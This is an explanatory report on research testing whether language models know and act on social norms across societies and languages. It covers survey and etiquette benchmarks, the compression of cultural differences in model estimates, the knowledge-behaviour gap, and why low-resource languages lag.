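# Do language models follow social norms across cultures and languages, and why do low-resource languages lag?

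## What it means for a language model to follow a social norm

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, such as how to apologise to a manager, how to answer a compliment or when to laugh. Most norms are unwritten, and they differ between societies. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People in most countries now ask chatbots for help with letters, apologies and awkward conversations, though the models learned from far more text in some languages than in others. Researchers want to know how well the models follow each society's norms, why they do worse in some languages, and whether examples written by people who know a culture can help.

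Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, use the everyday example of laughter, which suits a party but is out of place at a funeral. Someone who stays quiet during the burial shows adherence, which means behaving as the norm expects, while someone who laughs commits a violation. Whether a behavior is appropriate depends largely on the situation, and finer detail than "funeral" can matter too, since the same laugh may be welcome an hour later when the widow tells a funny story about her husband.

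### Norms, laws, values and conventions

Social norms rest on what people expect of one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry describes, a person prefers to follow a norm only if she believes both that others follow it and that others think people ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit rather than a norm, because people would keep doing it whatever their neighbours did.

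The same test separates norms from laws and personal values. A legislature can change a law on a fixed date and courts enforce it, whereas nobody can amend the rule about laughing at funerals that way, and people who break it get cold stares. Personal values are what an individual thinks is right, and they can differ completely from the norm. In a 1972 study by Dawes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords were. A poll of their private opinions would have missed what they believed about one another. Anyone who builds a test from survey data therefore has to check whether the questions were about respondents' own views or their beliefs about other people's.

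Conventions, such as units of measurement, help people coordinate. A visitor to France who gives a distance in miles confuses people but does not offend them. The distinction between conventions and social norms is not sharp, since people can come to resent a breach of convention, but it is useful. A model that switches to kilometres for a French reader has adapted to a local convention, which is weak evidence that it can decline an invitation politely in French.

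### Knowing, acting and wording

"Following a norm" covers at least three abilities, which are easy to confuse in testing. A model may know what a society expects, in the limited sense that its answers match what people there report. It may also act on that knowledge when nobody has raised the subject, and it may express the act in suitable words.

A model's knowledge of norms can be wrong even for large, well-documented societies. Eriksson and colleagues compared estimates from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a survey of everyday norms in 90 societies. Differences in questionnaire wording could not confound the comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, because respondents in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference the survey found between the two countries, whether the researchers asked in English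 or in Arabic.

A model may know a social norm but fail to follow it when carrying out a task. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of more than 50 papers, cites work by Qiu and colleagues on web agents, models that browse sites and carry out tasks for a user. The agents showed markedly weaker cultural and social awareness in live browsing than in simpler set-ups. For instance, an agent might correctly say which gifts give offence in a country, then order one of them because the request mentioned only a price.

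The clearest examples of norms about wording come from languages that build rank into grammar. Korean speakers choose among several speech levels to set the register, or level of formality, and use honorifics, words and endings that mark respect or rank. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025), a project that generates dialogues about norms in English, Chinese and Korean, includes a Korean conversation produced by an earlier method. The politeness level shifts abruptly partway through. One friend then rightly reassures another, but does so with a remark about being more careful next time, which sounds stiff and faintly preachy between equals.

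These differences affect how to interpret a score. A multiple-choice question about etiquette measures knowledge but not conduct. A single appropriateness rating for a whole dialogue combines all three abilities, so a clumsy verb ending can look like ignorance of the culture.

### Culture, country and language

In this report, culture means the norms, values and practices that members of a group share and pass on. No test measures all of it, so researchers use convenient proxies, each of which can mislead. Bagheri Nezhad lists the usual ones: countries, languages, value surveys, food and rituals.

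A language is a poor guide to a speaker's society when many societies share it. A model cannot tell from the use of Arabic alone whether the person asking a question lives in Algiers or Riyadh, and the comparison above shows that the difference can matter. English has the same problem, though many readers of an "English" score will not notice it. Hong and colleagues state that their "English" dialogues reflect norms of the United States, and that British, Australian or Canadian practice may differ.

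Models also have a default. When Eriksson and colleagues left the society's name out of the question, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was second closest. The default ratings matched the norms of real Americans less closely. In a ranking of the 90 societies by how close their surveyed norms were to these ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The default thus reflects a model's picture of American norms, which differs somewhat from the norms Americans reported.

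People within a country also disagree about social norms. A young employee at a Seoul start-up and a retired Korean civil servant may have different ideas of how to apologize properly to a manager. Tests seldom capture such differences. Wu and colleagues, cited by Bagheri Nezhad, surveyed 105 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for cultural alignment and found them concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. Even good survey data are skewed. In the 90-society survey, the average sample was 70% students, with a mean age of 28.

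### Where a model's norms come from

A language model learns norms at three stages. The first and largest is pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of each text. The model picks up norms from the novels, advice columns, forum arguments and film dialogue in this text, in whatever proportions they occur, without anyone deliberately teaching them. Some of what it learns in one language carries over to others, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

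Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters again by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen collection of text. Companies fine-tune their models before release, partly to make them helpful and polite, so how a chatbot behaves depends on its maker's choices as well as on text from the web. Researchers also fine-tune models, on a much smaller scale. For example, Hong and colleagues trained several models on 1,200 of their own norm-following dialogues in English and 1,200 in Chinese.

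Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so its effect ends with the conversation. The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It can name a society, describe the people involved, or include an exemplar, which is a worked example for the model to imitate. The prompt language may differ from the society's language, as when a researcher asks in English about Saudi weddings. A prompt can bring out knowledge the model already has or supply a little that it lacks.

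### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets for training and testing. The label is relative, and researchers most often borrow the ranking from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts languages into six classes. The ranking is based on how many labelled datasets (collections annotated by people for a task) each language has in the catalogues of two large distributors, and on how many Wikipedia pages it has, as a measure of unlabelled text. Each dataset counts as one, whatever its size.

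| Class | What its languages have | Share of languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Much text and many labelled datasets | 0.28% | English, Japanese |
| 4 | Much text, fewer labelled datasets | 0.72% | Korean, Russian |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too few labelled datasets | 1.13% | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 0.76% | Amharic, Swahili |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled datasets | 8.93% | Cherokee, Fijian |
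| 0 | Virtually nothing | 88.17% | Dahalo, Warlpiri |

Class 5 held only seven languages, and it still held seven after other researchers redrew the classes in 2022. English had far more resources than any of the other six, as *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) shows by counting those on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Chinese and Arabic are both in class 5 in the table that *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reproduces. But most of the Arabic spoken at home has fewer resources than that class suggests. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), for example, puts Egyptian Arabic in class 3.

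Current figures for web text show a similar pattern, though estimates for Chinese vary widely. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a language proficiency test from the translation company RWS, puts English at 41.06% of that archive, Chinese at 4.99%, Korean at 0.84%, Arabic at 0.65%, and Fijian at about 0.0001%. These shares depend on software that guesses the main language of each HTML page and, according to Common Crawl, recognises 160 languages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts Chinese at 1.3% of websites in August 2026, whereas OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which estimates pages across the whole web, puts it at 19.04%, nearly level with English. All three sources put Korean between 0.8% and 0.9%.

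*FineWeb2* (2025), a cleaned collection of web text in languages other than English, contains 543.5 billion words of Mandarin and 48.6 billion of Korean. Korean ranks thirteenth by word count, with about 85 times as much text as Swahili and 200 times as much as Amharic. Languages with less text also tend to have lower-quality text. In 70% of the collection's 1,868 pairings of a language with a script, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, which give a model little material for learning how to turn down a request from one's boss.

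Yet Hong and colleagues call both Korean and Chinese low-resource. None of these rankings supports them on Chinese, but Korean's status is somewhat debatable. *MLAIRE* (2026), a protocol for testing multilingual search, counts both classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. Burkert and colleagues place Korean in their top tier because every major laboratory invests specially in it, although Czech and Indonesian, a tier lower, have more text in the archive. But *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, leaves Korean off its list of 20 high-resource languages and includes Arabic, even though the model's data source had slightly more documents in Korean than in Standard Arabic.

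Part of the disagreement is over what "resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little agreement. Some used "resource" to mean plain text, many to mean labelled data, and others to mean speakers, linguists, software or money. The paper recommends naming the resource that is missing. By that standard, Korean can be called low-resource in a narrow sense, since neither of the two existing dialogue collections that Hong and colleagues use for comparison includes it. The label is much harder to defend for Chinese, since one of those collections supplied them with 1,116 Chinese dialogues annotated for norms, compared with 1,265 in English.

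How a language is labeled affects what we can conclude from a result. Suppose a method improves the tone of Korean dialogues about apology, using a model that already writes fluent Korean. This is weak evidence that the method would work in Amharic or Fijian, where the same model may still make basic grammatical errors. If the model gets Korean honorifics wrong even after training on tens of billions of words, the amount of text cannot fully explain the failure.

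Judging a model on a society's norms requires answering five questions in order. Which society's standard counts, and which people's within it? Does the test measure knowledge, conduct or wording? Who scores the answers, and do they know the culture? If the model does worse in one language, is the cause too little training text, the wrong kind of text, or a fault in the test? What would narrow the gap? This question comes last because a remedy for missing knowledge will do little for a model that has learned the rule but words it badly.

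## Testing whether models know what each society expects

Researchers have tested what models know about social norms against average ratings from surveys of ordinary people, etiquette guides compiled by experts, and lists of rules written by a language model. A model can do well against one of these answer keys and badly against another.

### Choosing an answer key

Surveys fit the definition of a norm best, because the people who answer them are the ones who are supposed to share the expectation. They also record how acceptable a behavior is. Eating on a bus may be slightly acceptable in one country and slightly unacceptable in the next, and a list of dos and don'ts cannot show how small that difference is. But surveys have limited coverage, because a questionnaire that has to work in dozens of countries can include only things people do in all of them, such as talking, eating and arguing.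 This leaves out most of the warnings a visitor would find in a guidebook.

Such a survey might also record private opinions rather than norms, as a poll of those landlords about unmarried couples would have. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who rates how appropriate it is to cry on a bus is mostly estimating a shared standard, not stating a preference. That seems right for most everyday behaviour, but the argument would fail where people misread one another, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone where that happens.

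Etiquette guides supply the detail that surveys lack. The Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, covers customs such as which hand to pass things with and whether to leave food on the plate. Its compilers interviewed members of each community and had community experts, religious leaders and academics check the results. Because the site aims to teach Australians about other cultures, it presumably focuses on customs that would surprise them and passes over rules that both countries share. It describes only the dominant culture of each country, and guides do not report how many people follow a rule or how much they mind when someone breaks it. *CultureForest* (2026), a newer benchmark that also takes its norms from the Atlas, includes a strictness check on whether people in the country would ever find it acceptable to violate the norm.

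An answer key takes the least human work when a model writes it. For *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT descriptions of situations. Each description specified ten factors, including the speakers' ages, their relationship and which of them had more power. ChatGPT then wrote norms for American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan culture and checked them itself, which left 155,929 norms. Raters from each culture scored 200 of their own culture's norms from 1 to 5, and the average for correctness was 3.83. Many norms ignored the details of the situation and were too general.

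Raters scored British norms 3.16 for correctness and Afghan norms 4.02, the opposite of what we would expect from the amount of available text. ChatGPT may have written worse rules for Britain, but each culture had its own raters, and the British ones may have been stricter. Circularity is a more basic weakness. If one model both writes and checks the answer key, the key will lack any norms that model never learned, and another model with the same gaps will still score well.

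### NormAd, a test built from an etiquette guide

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn Cultural Atlas rules for 75 countries into 2,633 short stories that never mention the country. In one, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested has to say whether his behaviour was acceptable. For Egypt the right answer is "no", because the Atlas advises guests there to leave a little food as a sign of abundance. For other stories the right answer is "yes", or "neutral" if the behaviour neither follows nor breaks the norm.

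The researchers varied how much information they gave the models. Given only the name of the country, the best models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7B) got 51% to 56% right, where guessing would give about a third. Adding a broad value, such as respect for the host's effort, raised their scores to between 59% and 63%. When the prompt stated the rule itself, Mistral reached 81.8% and GPT-4 87.6%, though GPT-4 had helped to write the test.

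People did better, but the human scores come from few people and, in one condition, few stories. Two Indian graduate students who saw the rule scored 95.6% on 480 stories. For the condition with a country and a value, three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, and their majority answers matched the key 91.6% of the time. This covers only 36 stories from three of the 75 countries. The gap of almost 30 points between people and models is probably too big to be due to chance, but a larger sample could easily change the exact human score. Nobody tested how well people do when given only the country.

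The models judged violations less accurately than good behaviour. Given only the country, the five best models averaged 75% on stories where the character followed the norm and 43% on stories where the character broke it. Rao and colleagues suspect a general tendency to agree, which would produce this pattern regardless of a model's knowledge of etiquette. But the gap narrowed to 94% against 85% when the models were given the rule, so missing knowledge must explain part of it. Someone unaware of the Egyptian custom, for example, would take Michael's clean plate for good manners.

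The "neutral" stories are a weaker part of the test. In one, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to an unexpected newcomer. Most readers would call that acceptable, but the answer key labels it "neutral" for Mexico because the accompanying rule, about complimenting the food, is irrelevant to what Alex did. People scored 98% on these stories and the models 42%, even with the rule. The gap may partly reflect how well each understood the label's special meaning. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of whether the benchmark measures what it should, takes its title from this problem.

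Newer models have not obviously done better. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) left out the neutral stories and reports that GPT-5 scored 59.2% without the country and 53.7% with it, where random guessing would score about 50%. The five older models averaged roughly 59% on the same two kinds of story when the prompt named the country. It would be odd if GPT-5 had learned less about etiquette than they had, and odder still if naming the country made its judgments worse. The wording of the prompt or the answer key may have affected this score as much as GPT-5's knowledge did.

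### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The September 2026 study by Eriksson and colleagues uses graded ratings as its answer key instead of yes-or-no labels. The ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Respondents rated the resulting 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the scenarios, so a society's average for one scenario typically rests on about 54 ratings.

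Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to predict the average rating that people in a named society would give a scenario. They asked every question five times and averaged the answers. They began with GPT-5, wrote down two predictions based on its results, and then tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held for all three models.

A model can get wrong how much societies differ or which ones are stricter, and the study measures these errors separately. Compression measures the first error by dividing the spread of the model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages, so a value below 1 means that the model makes societies look too alike. Cross-cultural accuracy measures the second as the correlation, across societies, between the model's estimates and the survey averages for the same scenario.

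Both are easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the scenario is singing on a bus, with four invented societies and two invented models.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| First model | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Every row averages zero, so each value is already its distance from the mean. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance. For the survey, the squares are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25 and give a standard deviation of about 1.12. For the first model, the squares are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13 and give a standard deviation of about 0.36. Compression is 0.36 divided by 1.12, or about 0.32, so the societies are about a third as far apart in the first model as they really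 are.

To calculate the correlation, we multiply each survey average by the model's estimate for the same society and add the results: 0.75 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.75 = 1.40. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(5 × 0.52), or about 1.61, gives about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The first model narrowly reverses the order of B and C but places the strictest and most relaxed societies correctly.

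The second model uses the same four numbers as the survey in a different order, so its spread matches the survey's exactly and its compression is 1. But the products are −0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and −0.75, which add up to zero, so the correlation is also zero and the estimates give no information about which societies differ from which.

The two models need different corrections. Tripling all the first model's estimates cuts its average error from 0.8 points to 0.4. The second model's average error is 1.5, and the best simple correction is to replace all its estimates with zero, which lowers the error to 1.0. Compression therefore makes a model less accurate if it has the pattern right, but limits the error if it doesn't.

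### How the four models did

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Correlation within a society | Respondents the model beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

Differences between societies were less than half as large in all four models' answers as in the survey, and the answers only weakly matched the survey's pattern of differences. Chance variation in the survey accounts for little of this. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, compression rose to between 0.47 and 0.54. Cross-cultural accuracy rose to between 0.26 and 0.40 when they also corrected for inconsistency in the models' repeated answers. Two other versions of the question, one with a scale from 0 to 100, gave much the same result.

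By these numbers, the real models are closer to the second invented model than to the first. Estimates that correlate with the truth at 0.3 have the smallest squared error when their spread is 0.3 times the true spread, and the models' estimates are more spread out than that. The comparison is rough because both figures are averages over 150 scenarios, but it suggests that telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would improve its compression score and make its answers worse.

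The researchers do not establish why the estimates are so similar. The models may lack the knowledge, the prompts may fail to bring it out, or the models may be bad at turning it into numbers. Within any one society, the models' ratings are spread across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey respondents' ratings, so a general tendency to use only a narrow part of the scale does not explain the similarity.

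Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking, and the other models ranked the behaviours in nearly the same order. The survey also asked why someone might disapprove of each scenario. The models did better on scenarios where more people answered that the behaviour was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, even after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed on the scenario. One explanation they offer is that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. A travel guide might warn couples about kissing in the street, but it is less likely to say how people feel about conversation on a bus. This explanation is still a guess, because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

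People also write a lot about contested moral issues, and scores on them can look much higher. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey, which covers such issues, and reports a correlation of about 0.90 for the best models. That figure is comparable with the 0.23 to 0.33 above only if it also comes from correlating societies one topic at a time. A correlation that pools topics would also be higher for a model that correctly predicts which acts people condemn nearly everywhere.

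### Is the gap a Western bias?

The models made smaller errors for societies that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. Most of this link disappeared, and for some models all of it, once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how far its average survey answers ranged between the least and the most acceptable scenarios.

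The range of a society's average ratings matters because the models' ratings range widely, so they are closer to those of any society whose averages do the same. Averages might be flatter in some countries because people there draw weaker distinctions between scenarios, or because more of them clicked through the questionnaire without reading it. The share of respondents who passed an attention check varied widely across societies. Range and development are also correlated (0.71), so the analysis cannot fully separate them. The safest reading is that the models' errors are larger for poorer societies, but this is not good evidence that the models know less about those societies.

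Another of the study's measures points away from a Western advantage, though its margins of error are wide. It measures how much of a society's departure from the world average on each scenario a model's estimates capture. All four models captured the most for Asian societies, between 0.26 and 0.44 of a point for every point of departure in the survey, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies.

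The evidence of a Western advantage is more consistent for moral values than for everyday manners. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped the others, especially those in the Middle East. In *EvalMORAAL*, correlations averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. It would be useful to know whether these gaps remain under the same controls.

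When the prompt names no society, the models default to US-like estimates. These estimates also closely match those for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which suggests that the default comes from English-speaking culture generally. It does not arise because the United States is typical in the models' estimates. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked each model's 90 sets of estimates by how close they were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st, depending on the model.

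The models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. For 26 of the societies, there is a similar survey from about twenty years earlier, so the researchers also asked the models to estimate what people would have said then. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini was right 65% of the time, and the other three models between 46% and 52%.

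### Asking in the local language

The survey respondents had answered in their own languages, but the models had to answer in English, which may have put the models at a disadvantage. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies, including China, South Korea and Rwanda, using the survey's translations. The gains were modest, with errors falling by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale with a range of five points and cross-cultural accuracy rising by 0.04 to 0.12.

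Compression improved more, moving between 22% and 69% of the way to 1. Claude's compression doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its cross-cultural accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Its estimates now varied across societies by nearly the right amount, but the differences were still mostly between the wrong societies.

A further experiment, which asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, helps explain this. When one language was used for all four countries, GPT-5.4's compression averaged about 0.36, the same as in English. When each country's own language was used, it rose to 0.75. GPT-5.4 apparently uses the rating scale a little differently in each language, and those differences look cultural when the model is asked about each society in a different language. For two of the four models, the extra variation matched the survey somewhat better, but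 the improvement was no larger than its standard error.

Arabic prompts did not help the models tell Algeria from Saudi Arabia, the two countries that shared a questionnaire. A line fitted through a model's estimates would have a slope of 1 if the model had fully recovered the surveyed differences between the two. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. The test was slightly harder because the Saudi survey had to leave out kissing, the behaviour on which the models do best. But each prompt named the country, so the models had that cue as well as the language.

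Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found something similar for moral judgments. The tested model's answers changed with the language of the question, but the changes did not match the differences between countries in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. This may be because what a model learns in one language fails to carry over to another. Prompting in the local language takes little effort and seems to do little harm, but it does not give the model knowledge of a particular society.

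### Why models can still beat most Americans

These results seem to conflict with a finding from a year earlier. Strimling and colleagues took 555 everyday scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview or whistling in an elevator, which 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9. They asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for each scenario. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's ratings were further off. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the predictions, and GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat between 96% and 99% of them.

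The comparison slightly favoured the models, because they had to predict the average rating while each person gave only their own. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), largely addressed this by asking 320 people to estimate the population average too. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if they had been asked simply whether the behaviour was right or wrong.

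The American result is sound, and it is compatible with the 90-society result because the two measure different things. To score high in one country, a model has to rank scenarios, for instance by rating shouting at a funeral as worse than eating in a park. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* shows that people nearly everywhere rank such scenarios in a similar way, and that the differences between societies are relatively small. A model that had learned only the world average for each scenario, and gave the same answer for every country, would correlate well with the survey in most societies but have no information about how they differ. The real models do somewhat better. Their estimates correlate with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across the scenarios within a society, and at 0.23 to 0.33 across societies within a scenario.

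If a traveller asks whether it is all right to sing in a library in Peru, a model will probably be right, because the answer hardly varies around the world. If she asks whether Peruvians would mind more than Chileans, the answer may be just as fluent but not much better than a guess.

The models' advantage over individuals also shrinks outside the United States. GPT-5 beat 99% of the Americans in the earlier study, without rounding, but in the later study it beat only 55% of respondents in the average society and 5% in the society where it did worst. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different scenarios and scales. Claude scored highest of the four models on this measure, at 82%, despite having the lowest cross-cultural accuracy, because its ratings were closer to the right overall level while the other models were too strict.

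The models also tend to make the same mistakes. In the American study, all four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The follow-up found that averaging several people's estimates greatly improved them, because people's errors tend to cancel out, while averaging several models' estimates helped very little. Combining estimates from people and models worked best. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right, which is also a problem when one model judges another's output.

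### How far to trust the averages

Low cross-cultural accuracy could result from problems with the survey rather than the models. The survey used convenience samples of whoever the local researchers could recruit, mostly students. If Peruvian students differ from other Peruvians, a model that described Peru correctly would score lower than it should. Eriksson and colleagues checked this in two ways. In the 54 societies with enough students, the averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all participants, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its cross-cultural accuracy was 0.30 instead of 0.28.

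The first check is less reassuring than it sounds, because a sample made up mostly of students will resemble its own students. Nationally representative surveys provide better evidence. Their national averages correlated with the samples' at between 0.73 and 0.85 on belief in God and on values about personal freedom and gender equality, so the samples capture real differences between countries, at least on these subjects. No representative survey of everyday norms exists to show whether the same is true of norms, but the data would have to be very bad for an excellent model to score only 0.3.

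An average also hides disagreement. A score of zero for flirting at work may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the country finds it charming and the other half offensive, and a model that predicts zero gets full marks either way. Such disagreement is common. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people agreed less about scenarios involving their own country than about those involving other countries, near or distant. Tests with one correct label per question hide even more disagreement. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object that such labels treat common sense as uniform, when people vary enormously in what they find obvious. For advice to a single user, the split may matter more than the average, and neither compression nor cross-cultural accuracy measures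 it.

Finally, the models may have been able to score higher. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without step-by-step reasoning. Gemini reasoned briefly before every answer, on the smallest budget Google's interface accepts, and GPT-5 reasoned at its default setting. The two models that reasoned had the highest scores for cross-cultural accuracy, but their lead over GPT-5.4 was small, and the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that reasoning helped. By the time the study appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic also had newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which the paper lists among its writing aids.

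## Testing whether models act on the norms they know

A model may state a norm correctly and then break it, like the web agent that orders an offensive gift. Asking directly whether a green hat is a good gift for a Chinese man is an easier test because the question names both the country and the object, so the model only has to recall that the hat suggests his wife is unfaithful. A request for St Patrick's Day presents for a colleague in Beijing doesn't mention a taboo, so the model has to recognise unprompted that one is relevant.

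A model can also reach the correct answer without using the local norm. *CultureForest* describes cases where a model correctly judged a behaviour inappropriate in a country, but based its judgement on general business etiquette. That approach fails when the local norm differs from general etiquette.

Researchers can separate knowing a norm from following it by asking a model about the norm directly and also giving it a task where the norm applies. A model that fails both tests probably doesn't know the norm. If it answers the direct question correctly but fails the task, it knew the norm, at least in a weak sense, and did not use it.

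### The same norm, asked directly and inside a task

In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories to build CulShield, a test of whether models act on the taboos they know. Yes-or-no questions check whether the model knows a taboo. "Trap" questions are ordinary requests that prompt the model to break the taboo without mentioning it. A third set changes the situation so that the behaviour is harmless (a green hat is a fine gift in Saudi Arabia), which exposes models that answer "no" to everything.

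In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 71% of the knowledge questions right but fell into 87% of the traps. Some of its correct answers were probably luck, since it also wrongly answered "no" to 11% of the harmless questions. Subtracting that 11% as a rough correction suggests that it knew about 60% of the taboos. Traps based on the other 40% could account for at most 40 of the 87 points, so the remaining 47 or so must come from taboos it knew, assuming each taboo has about the same number of questions of each kind. The trap rates may also look high because He and colleagues count answers that overlook a taboo as failures, as well as those that endorse it.

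*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten countries, using each country's main language. The cultural half of the benchmark covers 20 sensitivities per country. Each sensitivity has one short message in which the user unknowingly plans to break the norm, and five longer requests that mention the same breach in passing. For example, someone in Türkiye might mention throwing away bread, which people there consider disrespectful, while asking for help with a much larger task. Two native speakers per country chose the final items.

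Ten leading models recognised the problem in 83.2% of the short messages but only 49.9% of the longer requests, and all ten did worse on the longer ones. Neither the short messages nor the longer requests ask about the norm, so the models had to raise it themselves in both. The main difference was how much else the models had to handle, which suggests that much of the failure comes from having to deal with the rest of the task at the same time.

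Recognition varied widely between models and countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 76.1% of the embedded problems, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 11.5%. Across the ten models, the average was 69.5% for the United States, 59.8% for South Korea and 37.7% for India. Each country appears with only one language, so these scores cannot separate the effect of language from that of country. Prompts in English raised recognition for the non-European languages and lowered it for the European ones. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries. Most scored below 15%, though many are small.

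All the scenarios contain a breach, so a model that attached a cultural warning to every answer would get full marks. The judge looks for signs that the model recognised the problem, so a model that left out the offending detail without comment might get none. The benchmark therefore measures whether models point out breaches, which is only one way to follow a norm.

### Working out who the user is

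In those tests the relevant country is usually clear, but a model often has to work out where the user comes from. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this step separately with CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 short English conversations about 172 images. Versions of each conversation suggest users from up to ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

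In one conversation, the user shows a chatbot a picture of a thermometer and asks what the temperature is. A French user should get an answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. The researchers ask the model to guess the user's country and, separately, to answer the question, and they score only the unit of the answer. They vary the evidence about the user over six levels:

1. The question alone.
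2. A conversation with nothing to indicate a country.
3. A conversation that stops after one cue, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac.
4. A conversation that stops after two cues, the second of which might be a phone number in the French format.
5. The complete conversation, with both cues.
6. A conversation in which the user says "I am from France".

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, as expected, though 30% to 60% of their units were right. With one cue, they guessed the country correctly around 80% of the time, and with two, almost always. The share of suitable units rose much more slowly and was still lower than the share of correct country guesses when both cues were present. The gap narrowed somewhat when users stated their country, except in Llama 3.2, which apparently could not connect countries with their units.

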